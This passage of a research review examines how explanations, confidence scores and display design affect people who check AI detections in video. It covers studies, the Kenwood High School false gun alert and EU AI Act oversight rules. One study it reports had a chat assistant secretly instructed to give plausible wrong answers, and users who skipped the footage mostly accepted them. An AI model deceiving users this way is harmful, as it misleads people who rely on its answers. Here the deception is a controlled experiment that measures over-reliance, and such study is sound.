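In the face experiments, when the box people were given was right, their final box overlapped it by 92% in easy pictures but 67% in hard ones. They moved many correct boxes to the wrong place when they couldn't see the face clearly. An annotator working on blurred or dark video could make good pre-annotations worse in the same way.

### When the assistant gives wrong answers

A written alert makes it easy to skip the video. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens and the consequences. Their 917 participants answered questions about news and educational videos, such as which gallery the thieves broke into during the 2025 Louvre robbery. Each of the three rounds had three questions and three videos. The videos were less than a minute long for some participants and one to five minutes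 long for others.

A third of the participants had only the videos. Another third could also ask a chat assistant that had processed the videos. The rest had the same assistant, but in the last round, without telling them, the researchers instructed it to give plausible wrong answers. More than 90% of its answers in that round were wrong. Participants could use the videos and any assistant they had as much or as little as they liked.

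The researchers also recorded whether each person had watched more than half of the passage that contained the answer. For the longer videos, their figures work out as follows:

| Share of correct answers, longer videos | Watched the passage | Did not watch it |
|---|---|---|
| Videos only | 86% | 50% |
| Helpful assistant | 93% | 85% |
| Deceptive assistant | 81% | 17% |

With a helpful assistant, people who had not watched the relevant passage were almost as accurate as those who had. When the assistant became deceptive, accuracy fell sharply among people who had not watched the passage, and they gave about 60% of the answers on longer videos in that round. Those who had watched it were right 81% of the time, 12 points lower than with the helpful assistant but only 5 points lower than with videos alone. Results for short videos were similar. Average confidence stayed near 4.5 out of 5 in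 every condition, so people who had accepted a wrong answer felt about as sure as those who had found the right one.

People rarely checked the assistant's answers against the video. When an assistant was available, they answered 42% of questions by asking it without opening the video. They asked it first and then watched the relevant passage for 8% of questions about short videos and 10% of those about longer ones. These last two figures rose to 16% and 14% when the assistant was deceptive, so a minority of people evidently noticed that something was wrong.

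They also relied on the assistant more as the experiment went on. From the first round to the last, the share of answers that came from the assistant alone rose by 15 percentage points for short videos and 17 for longer ones. Everyone who used the deceptive assistant had already had two rounds of good help from it, and Møller and colleagues stress that their results reflect this earlier experience. No group had a deceptive assistant from the start, so the experiment can't show how much the good first impression contributed.

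The assistant saved participants about 10% of their time on short videos and 25% on longer ones. In the last round, the deceptive version saved 24% on the longer videos, compared with 37% for the helpful version, and saved no time on the short ones, perhaps because suspicious participants went back to the footage.

The table does not prove that watching the passage protects people from bad advice, because participants chose whether to watch, and careful people may have been more likely both to watch and to doubt the assistant. Participants also had little to lose from a wrong answer, unlike an operator who might send police to a station. The experiment didn't test explanations, since everyone with an assistant got plain chat answers. It is relevant to systems such as XAVAD and LATERN, which give an operator a fluent account of a clip that she could check against the video but may not.

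### Misplaced, extra and missing boxes

Reviewers also have to cope with errors in the boxes. In *Do Object Detection Localization Errors Affect Human Performance and Trust?*, de Witte (2023) asked online workers to count sea creatures in 30 still photographs of aquariums. About 36 people took part in each version of the task. De Witte created the errors by altering correct boxes in one of three ways: moving each box until its IoU with the correct one was 0.5, doubling the number of boxes by adding false ones, or removing half of them.

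| Boxes shown | Average counting error | Average time per picture | Trust, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 18.6 s | – |
| Correct | 1.5 | 17.0 s | 64 |
| Shifted | 1.3 | 29.7 s | 63 |
| Twice as many, half of them false | 2.5 | 21.9 s | 29 |
| Half of them missing | 2.2 | 17.9 s | 24 |

Shifted boxes slowed people down but did not significantly change their accuracy or trust. That makes sense for counting, because a shifted box still marks one creature. The result doesn't carry over to tasks where position matters. An annotator has to correct a shifted box, and on the railway platform a shifted box could put the suitcase's owner just outside the three-metre limit and trigger a false alert.

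Extra and missing boxes did more harm, increasing errors compared with correct boxes and cutting trust by more than half. But people still counted better with these faulty boxes than with none, so their low trust was a poor guide to whether the boxes helped. They also took about as long when half the boxes were missing as when all were present, which suggests they did not search much harder for unmarked creatures despite noticing that the software was unreliable. An operator who reviews only the objects a detector has marked may overlook the rest in the same way.

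How the software marked creatures also affected reviewers' accuracy. When de Witte replaced correct boxes with dots at their centres, the average error fell from 1.5 to 0.7, probably because overlapping boxes are hard to count. Trust was no higher with the dots.

### Heat maps in image search

The evidence that heat maps improve people's results comes from still images and is weak. Vasu, Hu and colleagues, in *Explainable, Interactive Content-Based Image Retrieval* (2021), tested heat maps with 476 online workers who searched about 123,000 photographs. Each search started from a picture of an object, such as a fork, and the worker had to find at least 12 more pictures containing one. The software returned the most similar photographs, the worker marked them as right or wrong, and the software used the marks to improve the ranking. Every worker did one search with heat maps and one without,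 for different objects.

The maps showed which part of each result had made it resemble the starting picture. Like D-RISE, the software hid parts of the result, but it measured how much less similar the two pictures became. If a worker looking for forks saw the heat on a plate, she could tell that the software had matched the wrong object.

For objects that usually appear in cluttered scenes, workers found an average of 18.9 correct pictures with heat maps and 17.7 without. After adjusting for differences in how often each object came up, Vasu and colleagues put the gain at 6.5% (p = 0.09), meaning that a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 9% of the time if the maps had no effect. The gain counts as significant only because the team set their threshold at 10% instead of the usual 5%. The 3.9% gain for small objects was not significant even at that threshold, and the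 maps did not help with uncluttered scenes. The team chose the objects after a pilot test suggested that heat maps helped more in varied scenes, so the gain might be smaller for an ordinary mix of searches.

In the cluttered scenes, workers took 589 seconds with the heat maps and 441 without, so they found about 1.9 correct pictures per minute with the maps and 2.4 without. The extra time might explain why they found more correct pictures in total with the maps, since people who search longer can be expected to find more.

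Workers' opinions of the maps were favourable but inconsistent. Most (83%) agreed at least slightly that the maps helped them understand how the system "thinks". But 58% agreed that they would rather repeat the task with the maps, and 60% agreed that they would rather repeat it without them.

An analyst who searches recorded video has a similar task, because she also rejects false matches in a ranked list. A heat map might help her reject a crowded frame in which the software has matched a rucksack instead of a suitcase. It is unknown whether heat maps would help often enough to justify the time spent looking at them.

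### Explanations in other AI-assisted decisions

The mixed results for video are in line with research on other decisions. Raees and Papangelis reviewed experiments that tried to improve people's reliance on AI, with explanations or by other means, and counted seven with positive effects, five with negative effects and six with no clear effect. The methods with no effect on appropriate reliance included explanations that list the influence of individual features or show similar examples. They also note that researchers have often found that explanations cause over-reliance. The methods with positive effects mostly made people think harder before they accepted the AI's advice.

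A heat map is like a list of influential features, except that the person can compare it with the picture immediately. The closest parallel to the 2020 cooking experiment is therefore an explanation that helps people check the AI's answer for themselves, rather than one that gives them reasons to believe it. A mark that leads to the moment when someone cuts the carrot does this, and so does an outline around the bag a man is said to have stolen. A score of 60% for "carrot" gives the reviewer much less to check.

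According to Raees and Papangelis, people are less likely to over-rely on AI when a correct answer is worth much more to them than the effort of finding it. Online workers who lose nothing by being wrong may therefore accept wrong answers more readily than a security operator would. But an operator who has already opened dozens of false alerts may expect little benefit from checking the next one, and could start dismissing alerts unchecked, including true ones.

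## Effects on review time and workload

An explanation takes time to read, so it speeds up review only if it saves more viewing time than that. A reviewer may also get through more clips in an hour but be more tired at the end of it, and operators of live cameras have to stay alert while nothing happens. Studies therefore need to measure completion time, mental effort and sustained attention separately.

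Software usually measures completion time from when a person opens a clip to when she submits her answer. These times can be unreliable. Xu, Lien and Höllerer (2023), in *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task*, discarded 420 of 2,780 recorded times, mainly because the timer kept running when someone left a window idle and restarted when they resumed saved work.

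The standard questionnaire for mental effort is NASA-TLX, the Task Load Index. After a task, people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance from 0 to 100, where a high performance rating means poor performance. The simplest score is the average. If a reviewer's ratings are 70, 10, 80, 60, 40 and 40, her score is 300 / 6 = 50. In the fuller version, she also picks which scale mattered more in each pair, and her choices give each scale a weight. The average can hide a trade-off, since her simple score stays at 50 if an explanation lowers time pressure by 20 points but raises mental demand by 20.

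Researchers measure sustained attention by spreading targets through a long recording and comparing the share people find early with the share they find late. If a group finds 80% of the targets in the first half-hour and 50% in the last, the drop is called a vigilance decrement. Grier and colleagues (2003) describe such tasks as demanding and often highly stressful. The evidence they cite suggests that people miss targets because their mental resources run down, not because they become drowsy. If so, a long explanation could use up some of the attention an operator needs for the next alert.

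### When an explanation saves time

Here is a simple model with invented numbers. Watching a full clip takes 60 seconds, while reading an explanation and checking the segment it marks takes 15. The explanation is wrong in a share q of cases, and the reviewer then watches the whole clip. Her average time per clip is

15 + 60q seconds

Suppose a reviewer takes 15 seconds to check an explanation and 60 seconds to watch the full clip, and still needs to watch the clip for a fraction q of alerts. The average review time is then 15 + 60q seconds. This is 27 seconds at q = 0.2, less than half the time for the full clip, but 60 seconds at q = 0.75, where the explanation saves no time. In general, if checking takes r seconds and the full clip takes T, explanations save time only when q is below 1 − r/T. With 15 seconds of checking, that limit is 25% for a 20-second clip and 97.5% for a ten-minute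 one. Explanations can therefore save much more time for an analyst with long recordings than for an operator whose alerts come with short clips.

The model assumes that the reviewer notices every wrong explanation. If she notices only a share d of them, her average time falls to 15 + 60qd, but she may get the other clips wrong. With q = 0.2:

| Wrong explanations she notices | Average time | Clips she may get wrong |
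|---|---|---|
| All | 27 s | 0% |
| Half | 21 s | 10% |
| None | 15 s | 20% |

Reviewers can work faster by noticing less, so review time is a misleading measure of performance without accuracy. In the 2020 cooking-video experiment, people given mismatched explanations were faster but less accurate than people given answers alone.

If the marked segment shows no suitcase, the alert may be false, or it may be true and the software has marked the wrong moment. In the earlier example, 100 of the 109 alerts were false. Suppose the software marks the wrong moment in 20% of the true ones. An operator who watches the full clip whenever the marked segment shows no suitcase would watch about 102 full clips. She would average 71 seconds per alert, which is longer than she would need without explanations. If she dismissed those clips immediately, she would average 15 seconds but miss about two of the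 nine true alerts.

The operator avoids this choice only if the explanation lets her confirm or reject the detection. For example, an outline around a supposed suitcase lets her reject the detection if the object is plainly a bench, but a time marker that leads to an empty platform leaves her unable to do either.

### Is checking worth the effort?

A reviewer can also save effort by accepting the system's answer without checking it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) argue that over-reliance is partly a strategic choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. Their experiments tested AI-assisted decisions in general, not video review.

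Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced over-reliance on AI when the task was hard, because people then had more reason to use the explanation. Earlier studies had found no such reduction. When an explanation was harder to understand, people used it less and relied too much on the AI's answer. Over-reliance fell when participants could earn a larger bonus for doing the task properly.

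In the time model, the gap between 15 and 60 seconds affects behaviour as well as speed. A reviewer has a good reason to open a marked segment if the alternative is a minute of watching. If she needs 50 seconds to make sense of several heat maps, she may skip them and accept the alert, or dismiss it if she is used to false alerts.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also used a method called Cognitive Effort Discounting, which measures how much money people will give up for an easier version of a task. For example, if a reviewer would rather earn £9 with clear explanations than £10 with confusing ones, the clarity is worth at least £1 to her. Participants gave up money for AI help on a harder task and for explanations that were easier to understand. The method is a useful check on questionnaires because people have to pay for what they prefer, though a reviewer might also pay for a clear explanation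 that is wrong.

### Judging clips from the stated evidence

More than a decade ago, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested whether people could review video quickly from the evidence a system listed. In this test, called Multimedia Event Recounting and run as part of TRECVID, systems searched a large collection of clips for events such as rock climbing or changing a tyre. They also had to produce a "recounting", a list of the evidence for the event, for each clip they flagged. Each item had a short description, confidence and importance scores, and pointers to the relevant times and regions of the picture.

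NIST's *TRECVID 2013 Multimedia Event Recounting (MER) Evaluation Plan* (2013) gives the procedure. A judge studied a written definition of the event, read the descriptions and played the short pieces of video or sound that they pointed to. She then decided from the recounting whether the clip contained the event, or said that she could not tell. The two main measures were

accuracy = clips judged correctly / clips judged

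review time = time spent judging / total length of the clips

Suppose a judge has six clips with a total length of 12 minutes. If she takes 3 minutes and gets five right, her accuracy is 83% and her review time is 25% of the clips' total length.

*Multimedia Event Detection and Multimedia Event Recounting Tasks* (Fiscus, Sanders and colleagues, 2013) describes a NIST test in which ten judges assessed recountings from ten teams. For each of ten events, NIST aimed to use four clips that contained the event and two false detections. Someone who always answered "yes" would be right for 67% of such clips, but for only 8% of the 109 platform alerts. High accuracy in the NIST test would therefore give little assurance that an operator could reject false alerts.

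The review-time measure also leaves out part of the work. A judge who couldn't tell received no credit for that clip if the recounting was the reason, but she did not have to watch the whole clip to find out, as a working reviewer often would. If the judge in the example were unsure about one two-minute clip and watched it in full, her total would rise from 3 minutes to 5, or 42% of the footage. The evaluation also compared systems with one another and not with people working without recountings, so it could not measure how much time the evidence saved.

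NIST wanted the recounting to contain the evidence the system had actually used, but neither measure tested this. Judges also graded, from 0 to 4, how well each description fitted its piece of video. At least one system gave the same description, "visual content matches examples", to everything it found. *ISOMER* reports that another system, its developers' own, performed best in 2013. That system picked out segments that distinguished an event from other footage and described them by the objects, actions, scenes, speech and on-screen text it recognised.

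### Time saved by pre-annotation

Software can save annotators time without explaining its suggestions. In *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues (2025) asked 18 volunteers to divide videos into segments and label each as normal or abnormal. Each volunteer annotated five videos with segments proposed by a model and five without. The display showed a typical frame for each proposed group but didn't explain the grouping.

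With the proposals, the average time per video fell 23%, from 190 to 146 seconds. The paper's better-known figure, 35%, is the median time saving among the 72% of volunteers who worked faster with the proposals. The other five volunteers did not save time. The saving was larger when the team left out the first four videos, which suggests that people needed some practice in checking proposals instead of starting from scratch.

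Volunteers had to watch each video in full before they began, so the proposals saved time on marking and labelling but not on the first viewing. An explanation of an alert has to save time by making some of the viewing unnecessary. The 23% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much time explanations would save an operator.

The proposals don't seem to have lowered quality, but the test of this is weak. Gutiérrez and colleagues compared each person's labels with a consensus, and agreement was 0.64 with proposals and 0.63 without, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is chance. But half of the labels behind the consensus came from people who had seen the proposals, so a mistake that the model suggested to several of them could have become part of the consensus. People with proposals also agreed with one another more (0.67 against 0.62). The proposals may have helped them find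 clearer boundaries, or may have shifted all their labels in the same direction.

### Why a missed object costs more than a false one

Xu and colleagues studied a more laborious task, in which 78 professional annotators drew boxes around faces in 30-second videos so that software could blur them. A face left unmarked in even one frame can reveal a person's identity, so the annotators had to check all 900 frames of each video. A third worked by hand, a third corrected the output of a "restrained" AI that kept only detections with high scores, and a third corrected the output of a "zealous" AI that kept almost all detections.

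| | By hand | Restrained AI | Zealous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score the software kept | – | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| F1 score before correction | – | 93.4% | 90.9% |
| F1 score after correction | 94.5% | 96.9% | 96.8% |
| Average time per video | 1.05 h | 0.91 h | 0.73 h |

The zealous AI started with worse boxes, but people finished sooner and missed fewer faces with it than with the restrained AI. This is because false tracks are quicker to fix than missing faces. An annotator can delete a false track with two clicks, however long it lasts, but to add a missing face, she has to draw a box and adjust it in many frames. Suppose deleting a track takes 5 seconds and adding a face takes 120. Fixing one false track and four missing faces from the restrained AI would then take 485 seconds, compared with 180 seconds for twelve false tracks and one missing face from the zealous AI.

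The zealous AI had a different tracker from the restrained AI as well as a lower threshold. Xu and colleagues had watched annotators lose time on duplicate boxes and very short tracks, so they designed the zealous AI's tracker to remove both. The restrained AI used ByteTrack, which was not designed for human correction. Some of the time saved may therefore come from the better tracker. In videos with only about one face per frame, the three groups' times did not differ significantly.

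The team also tried a simple form of explanation in a pilot study, labelling boxes "Certain" or "Uncertain" according to the detector's score. Screen recordings and comments showed that the labels complicated the task and caused confusion, so the team dropped them. The labels only restated the score, so a marked segment or an outline might have worked better. The pilot is one of the few direct observations of how extra information affects video annotators' work, though it did not include a workload score such as NASA-TLX. The NIST judges' feedback is similarly informal. Some found the task tedious, but nobody measured whether better recountings made it less so.

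Opinions about effort can also depend on when people are asked. Annotators in both AI groups said at first that the AI made the task easier. After annotating another 12 videos by hand, they preferred the manual method in several respects, even though both groups had been faster with the AI. Those who had used the restrained AI were slower in this manual round than the other two groups. One reason Xu and colleagues suggest is that these annotators had grown used to incomplete boxes.

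An operator watching live alerts doesn't have to add missing boxes as an annotator does, so the balance between false and missed detections is different. False alerts take her attention away from the other cameras, so a very low threshold that suits annotators could overwhelm her.

### Alerts on live video

Annotators who work live can't pause to study a suggestion. In *Man and the Machine*, Radeta, Freitas and colleagues tested live AI suggestions with 34 people who labelled dolphins, whales, seals, turtles and seabirds in video. The suggestions helped non-experts most, especially when an animal was only partly or briefly visible. Experts did about as well as the AI or better. People had the most difficulty marking when an animal appeared and disappeared, and with AI help their labels could continue after it had gone. This suggests that in security work, live suggestions would help new operators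 more than experienced ones, although looking for a thief is a different task from looking for sea animals.

Nguyen, Feng and Liu (2015), in *Hotspot*, tested how people cope with several alerts at once. Fourteen people without surveillance experience watched 16 simulated cameras and clicked on videos with suspicious events, such as someone dropping a bag. They worked without a detector, with a detector that drew red boxes around what it detected, and with a display called Hotspot that also copied every video with an alert into one small area. The researchers simulated the detector too, so they could set its errors. They excluded two participants who often clicked on videos without an important event.

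People found more events with either kind of alert than without a detector, in all four scenarios. They found significantly more with Hotspot than with boxes alone in only one, a quiet scenario in which the detector caught all 18 important events and raised 12 false alarms. In that scenario, people found 86% of the events with Hotspot and 68% with boxes. In a busier scenario, the detector caught 39 of 42 events and raised 27 false alarms, but people found only 59% of the events with Hotspot and 52% with boxes.

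In the busy scenario, people missed many events that the detector had already marked. Participants said that other events began and ended while they looked at a false alarm. Each event lasted five seconds, and checking an explanation takes 15 seconds in the model above, so an operator who stopped to read about one alert could miss the next three.

### Attention over ninety minutes

Some of Nguyen and colleagues' participants said the alerts made the task less boring. Boredom matters more over a shift than in the study's two-minute trials. Donald, Donald and Thatcher (2015), in *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance*, had 42 full-time CCTV operators look for four types of behaviour in a 90-minute video. The group as a whole showed no vigilance decrement.

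They then added 31 novices and divided the operators into generalists and specialists by the kind of surveillance they did at work. Detection declined over time among the novices and generalists. Specialists kept up their performance for the first hour and then improved. The average for all operators had hidden this difference. Overall, the 73 participants detected half of the target behaviours and raised many false alarms.

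Sellers of video software can make these results sound simpler than they are. Norton, of the software company Milestone Systems, describes a decline in concentration after 20 to 30 minutes and cites the study of 42 operators, who he says detected only about half the targets. But that figure includes the novices, and the operators as a group showed no decline.

Attention may not fall steadily. *Task disengagement and implications for vigilance performance in CCTV surveillance*, which also covers 42 operators and 31 novices on a 90-minute task, reports that people drifted in and out of engagement in different ways. An alert might bring a reviewer's attention back at the right moment, and an explanation might then help her catch up with what she had missed. To test that, researchers would need sessions of at least 90 minutes, with both generalists and specialists.

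## When and how to show explanations during review

The same heat map or sentence can affect a reviewer differently depending on when it appears and what is next to it. A designer can show it before or after the reviewer has formed her own view, keep it on screen or show it only when she clicks, and add a score or a chat window. Most of the experiments on these choices used photographs of meals and birds, or data from drone networks, so their results suggest what to test on video alerts but don't establish what works there.

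### Before or after the reviewer decides

An operator who watches a clip before reading the software's label can compare the label with her own opinion, whereas one who reads "suitcase" first will look for a suitcase. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this approach and two other ways to make people stop and think, which they call cognitive forcing. Their 199 participants, most of whom had advice from an AI, chose lower-carbohydrate ingredients for pictured meals. One design asked for a decision before showing the advice, another made people wait for it, and a third showed it only if they clicked.

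People accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than with displays that presented the advice and supporting information together. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, so a security company that let its operators vote on a display could easily choose the one that reduces over-reliance least. The designs also helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than people who don't.

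Deciding first still leaves a lot of over-reliance. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, had 108 online participants compare two photographs of meals and pick the better one for someone with type 2 diabetes. For each of 20 questions, participants answered alone, then saw the AI's choice and could change their answer. Finally they saw one of six kinds of support, such as a written reason, and could change it again. When the AI's choice contradicted the first answer, the second step went as follows:

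| First answer | AI's choice | Kept the first answer | Switched to the AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 109 | 94 |
| Wrong | Right | 281 | 200 |

All participants decided alone before seeing the AI's answer. They kept 54% of their right answers when the AI was wrong and 58% of their wrong answers when the AI was right, so deciding first seems to have made them stubborn without making them much better at telling good advice from bad. Their overall accuracy rose only from 65% to 68%, although the AI was right 78% of the time. Because no one skipped the first decision, the experiment can't show how many more right answers people would have given up without it.

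A live operator opens the clip only because of an alert, but the display could still hide the label, score and heat map until she has recorded "yes", "no" or "unsure". If this added 10 seconds to each of the 109 alerts in the earlier example, reviewing them all would take about 18 minutes longer. The time marker should stay visible, because explanations probably helped in the 2020 cooking experiment by taking people to the right moment. A sensible order to test would be to show her the marked moment, record her judgement, and then show the label, score and heat map.

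If annotators had to draw their own boxes before seeing any pre-annotations, the pre-annotations would no longer save them time. A team could instead hide the pre-annotations for a small random sample, which would also show how much the software's boxes influence the rest of the work.

### Always visible or on request

An explanation that appears only on request keeps the video uncluttered, and a reviewer who asks for it presumably wants to read it. But a reviewer who already trusts the software may never ask, as may have happened in the 2021 kitchen experiment.

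Panigrahi, Kim and colleagues compared fixed and interactive explanations in *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025). Their 24 participants, including some experts in birds or machine learning, looked at mock-up explanations for software that identifies birds in photographs. The explanations were heat maps, lists of concepts, and prototypes, which are patches of training images that a model compares with the new photograph. Each type had one fixed version and three interactive versions.

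Participants' favourite version was an overlay that appeared when they pointed at something, rather than a fixed display. Pointing at a heat map brought up the name of the nearest part of the bird, and pointing at "wing" in a list of concepts put a dot on the wing. Participants found it easier to connect places in the picture with names this way than with any other version. On the railway platform, an operator who pointed at the red patch on the bench might see the word "armrest". She would then know what is at that spot, but not what the detector responded to.

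### Fixed or interactive

The other two versions in the bird study gave people more control. In one, people used a slider to hide or reveal parts of the explanation by importance, and half the participants said this made the display less overwhelming. Some started with everything showing and removed details, while others started with little and added more.

The remaining version let people edit the bird, such as by changing a red wing to blue, and see how the explanation and the software's answer changed. This should help because a heat map doesn't show what would have happened if the suspicious thing had been different. Most participants (20 of 24) found it useful for understanding the software in general. But six parts with two options each gave 64 possible birds, and half the participants were overwhelmed. In 61 of 72 trials, participants changed one part at a time and changed it back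 before trying the next.

Panigrahi and colleagues recommend allowing only one edit at a time and providing a default view that makes sense without interaction. They also warn that people might keep editing until the explanation agrees with what they already believed. A developer investigating why benches keep triggering suitcase alerts has time to experiment with edits, but an operator handling a live alert usually does not.

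These results are about preferences and ease of use. Participants named the parts of a bird that the explanation showed as most and least important, and did not have to decide whether the software was right. They also rated their understanding of the model about the same for all four versions.

### Asking the software questions

A chat window is the most flexible kind of interaction because reviewers can ask in their own words why something was flagged. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) compared a chat window with an ordinary dashboard, though for drone network security rather than video. The software classified network and flight data as normal or as an attack, and 57 people with some knowledge of AI checked its verdicts on 20 alerts, 14 of which it had classified correctly.

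A third of the participants saw only the verdicts. Another third had a dashboard with four kinds of explanation, including the features that mattered most and a tool for changing values to see what happened. The last third could get the same information by chatting with a language model. Everyone recorded a decision before and after using their display.

| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
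| Accuracy | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Agreement with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Relative AI reliance | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Relative self-reliance | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Relative self-reliance was 11% with the chat window, so people who had been right almost always switched to the software's answer when it was wrong. The chat group was about 70% accurate, which is what they would have scored by agreeing with every verdict. The dashboard group was slightly more accurate, but also abandoned most of its correct answers when the software was wrong. Participants rated the chat window a little more useful than the dashboard (4.10 versus 3.90) and trusted the two about equally.

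Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a coherent answer in plain language made the advice easier to accept without checking. They recommend cognitive forcing, such as making people point to the evidence before they confirm, but did not test it. Their statistical tests compare all three groups at once, so the gap between chat and dashboard is less certain than the drop from the group without explanations.

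Video reviewers have an advantage over the people checking network data in this study because they can look at the clip, while network data offers nothing recognisable at a glance. Each reply in a chat window could use this advantage by opening the relevant moment with the object outlined. Replies that only describe the footage could mislead the reviewer.

### One explanation or several, with or without a score

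A second explanation is most valuable when it can contradict the first, as the output of XAVAD's vision-language model can contradict its detector's. A heat map and a caption from the same captioning model may agree only because they share an error, and two agreeing explanations look more convincing than one.

The experiments provide little evidence about how many kinds of explanation to show at once. The drone study offered four kinds together, and Chen, Luo and Sra gave each group of 18 people only one. Their comparison of pictures and text is also unusable, because the paper contradicts itself. They write in one passage that visual explanations (outlined and labelled foods) raised accuracy and in the next that these did not, and in the abstract they credit written explanations instead.

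One participant said they wanted to choose the other meal because the AI had mentioned pizza on a plate that plainly had none. A reviewer can use a named object to judge the AI's answer only if she can check the object against the picture.

A confidence score should help reviewers decide where to spend their effort. In the meal study, showing confidence raised accuracy (p = 0.004), but the display had two scores: the AI's confidence in its choice and an estimate of how likely the participant was to choose correctly. The software that made this estimate received the correct answer in its instructions, so a low estimate could have been a hint that the obvious choice was wrong. The gain may therefore not carry over to a system that doesn't know the answer. Chen and colleagues found no significant gain from asking people to enter their own confidence or from showing them questions to reflect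 on.

In the drone study, the researchers included wrong verdicts with high confidence scores so that participants couldn't rely on the score. Detectors also make such errors in ordinary use, particularly on new kinds of footage. A less misleading display would replace "0.9" with a record from the same site, such as "8 of the last 100 alerts with this score were real". Someone would have to log the outcome of every alert, and the record would go out of date when the cameras, season or software changed.

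### The Kenwood High School alert

On 20 October 2025, a gun detector made by Omnilert flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student who had a bag of Doritos and was waiting outside Kenwood High School for a ride home. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025) gives the times.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's system issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
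| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer arrives |

Police drew their guns, handcuffed Allen and searched him 17 minutes after the reviewers had correctly cancelled the alert. According to an account of the state inspector general's report in The Banner, a local news outlet, fifteen people received the alert. The principal, who acted on it, opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. She noticed the cancellation only after speaking to the police. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could make someone overlook the separate message saying that the alert was over.

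Other people saw the alert before the reviewers who cancelled it. In *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, an Omnilert spokesperson told CBS News that the image closely resembled a gun and that the company had "verified and forwarded" it within seconds. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* reports that the four detained students filed a lawsuit in November 2026 alleging that the alert carried a confidence of 90%. No court has ruled on the allegations.

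Unless this alert was very unusual, the 90% did not mean a 90% chance of an emergency. According to the inspector general, fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts in the county's schools required anyone to contact the police. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports the lawsuit's stronger claim that more than 99% were false positives. The two claims differ because an alert can correctly identify a gun that needs no response, such as one in a police officer's holster.

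A good explanation might have helped at two points. If an outline had shown the company's staff which object the software had classified as a gun, they might have recognised the bag and stopped the alert. But Omnilert says its policy is to forward anything that could be a firearm, so they might have sent it anyway. The principal might also have had doubts if the alert had marked the bag and included a note that the software had reacted to how a hand held it. But she had already enlarged the picture and still reported it, and a red patch over the hand could have made the image look more alarming.

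According to the lawsuit, the principal opened the original alert more than ten minutes after the event and sent a screenshot to the school's officer. The reviewers had cancelled the alert, but that message was elsewhere on her phone. A heat map or caption could not have shown her the cancellation, and a more detailed explanation could have kept her looking at the image for longer. If the link had opened a page with the current status printed across the image, such as "Cancelled at 7:06 by School Safety", she could have seen the cancellation there, and her screenshot would have included it. The status line should stay in place when someone zooms in.

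The display also needs to suit each person's role. Baltimore County Public Schools says that only its safety department validates or cancels alerts, and that other staff receive them for awareness. Those other staff don't need a persuasive picture before the review is finished. The inspector general recommended reconsidering how many people receive alerts, and having staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same format. Omnilert now says that "a canceled alert must stay canceled" (statement to WMAR-2 News, in *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*).

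### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
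- interpret the output correctly, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools available
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

The third point comes closest to requiring explanations, but it doesn't require a particular form, such as heat maps or text. The second concerns awareness of automation bias, and Article 14 doesn't set a minimum number of wrong outputs that reviewers have to catch. A warning on the login screen might partly satisfy the wording without changing what anyone does. The results from the meal and drone studies are a reason to measure reviewers' behaviour as well as their awareness.

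Whether a video system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. Annex III of the Act lists the relevant uses:

| Use of video | On the high-risk list? |
|---|---|
| Identifying people at a distance, for example by matching faces to a watch list | Yes |
| Recognising emotions, or inferring sensitive traits from people's bodies, where the law allows it | Yes |
| Watching students for cheating in tests | Yes |
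| Monitoring and evaluating workers' behaviour | Yes |
| Detecting people in border control | Yes |
| Acting as a safety component in the management of road traffic | Yes |
| Finding a suitcase or gun without identifying or assessing anyone | Not as such |

A listed system can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work, unless it profiles people. Systems can also count as high-risk if they are safety components of regulated products such as machinery. The platform's suitcase detector and a European version of the Kenwood system could therefore fall outside Article 14, even though a false gun alert can be more dangerous than many errors made by systems the article covers.

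For identification at a distance, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control. Three people had reviewed the alert at Kenwood, so a rule about the number of reviewers would not have been enough. Article 26 requires the organisation using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This addresses the problem more directly, provided that nobody outside the group can disregard the review and act on the alert.

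These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for the uses in Annex III. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Explanations from vendors

A vendor may describe a confidence score, a heat map or a caption as "explainability". Until someone tests the feature, a buyer can't know whether it reflects what the detector did or whether reviewers make fewer mistakes with it.

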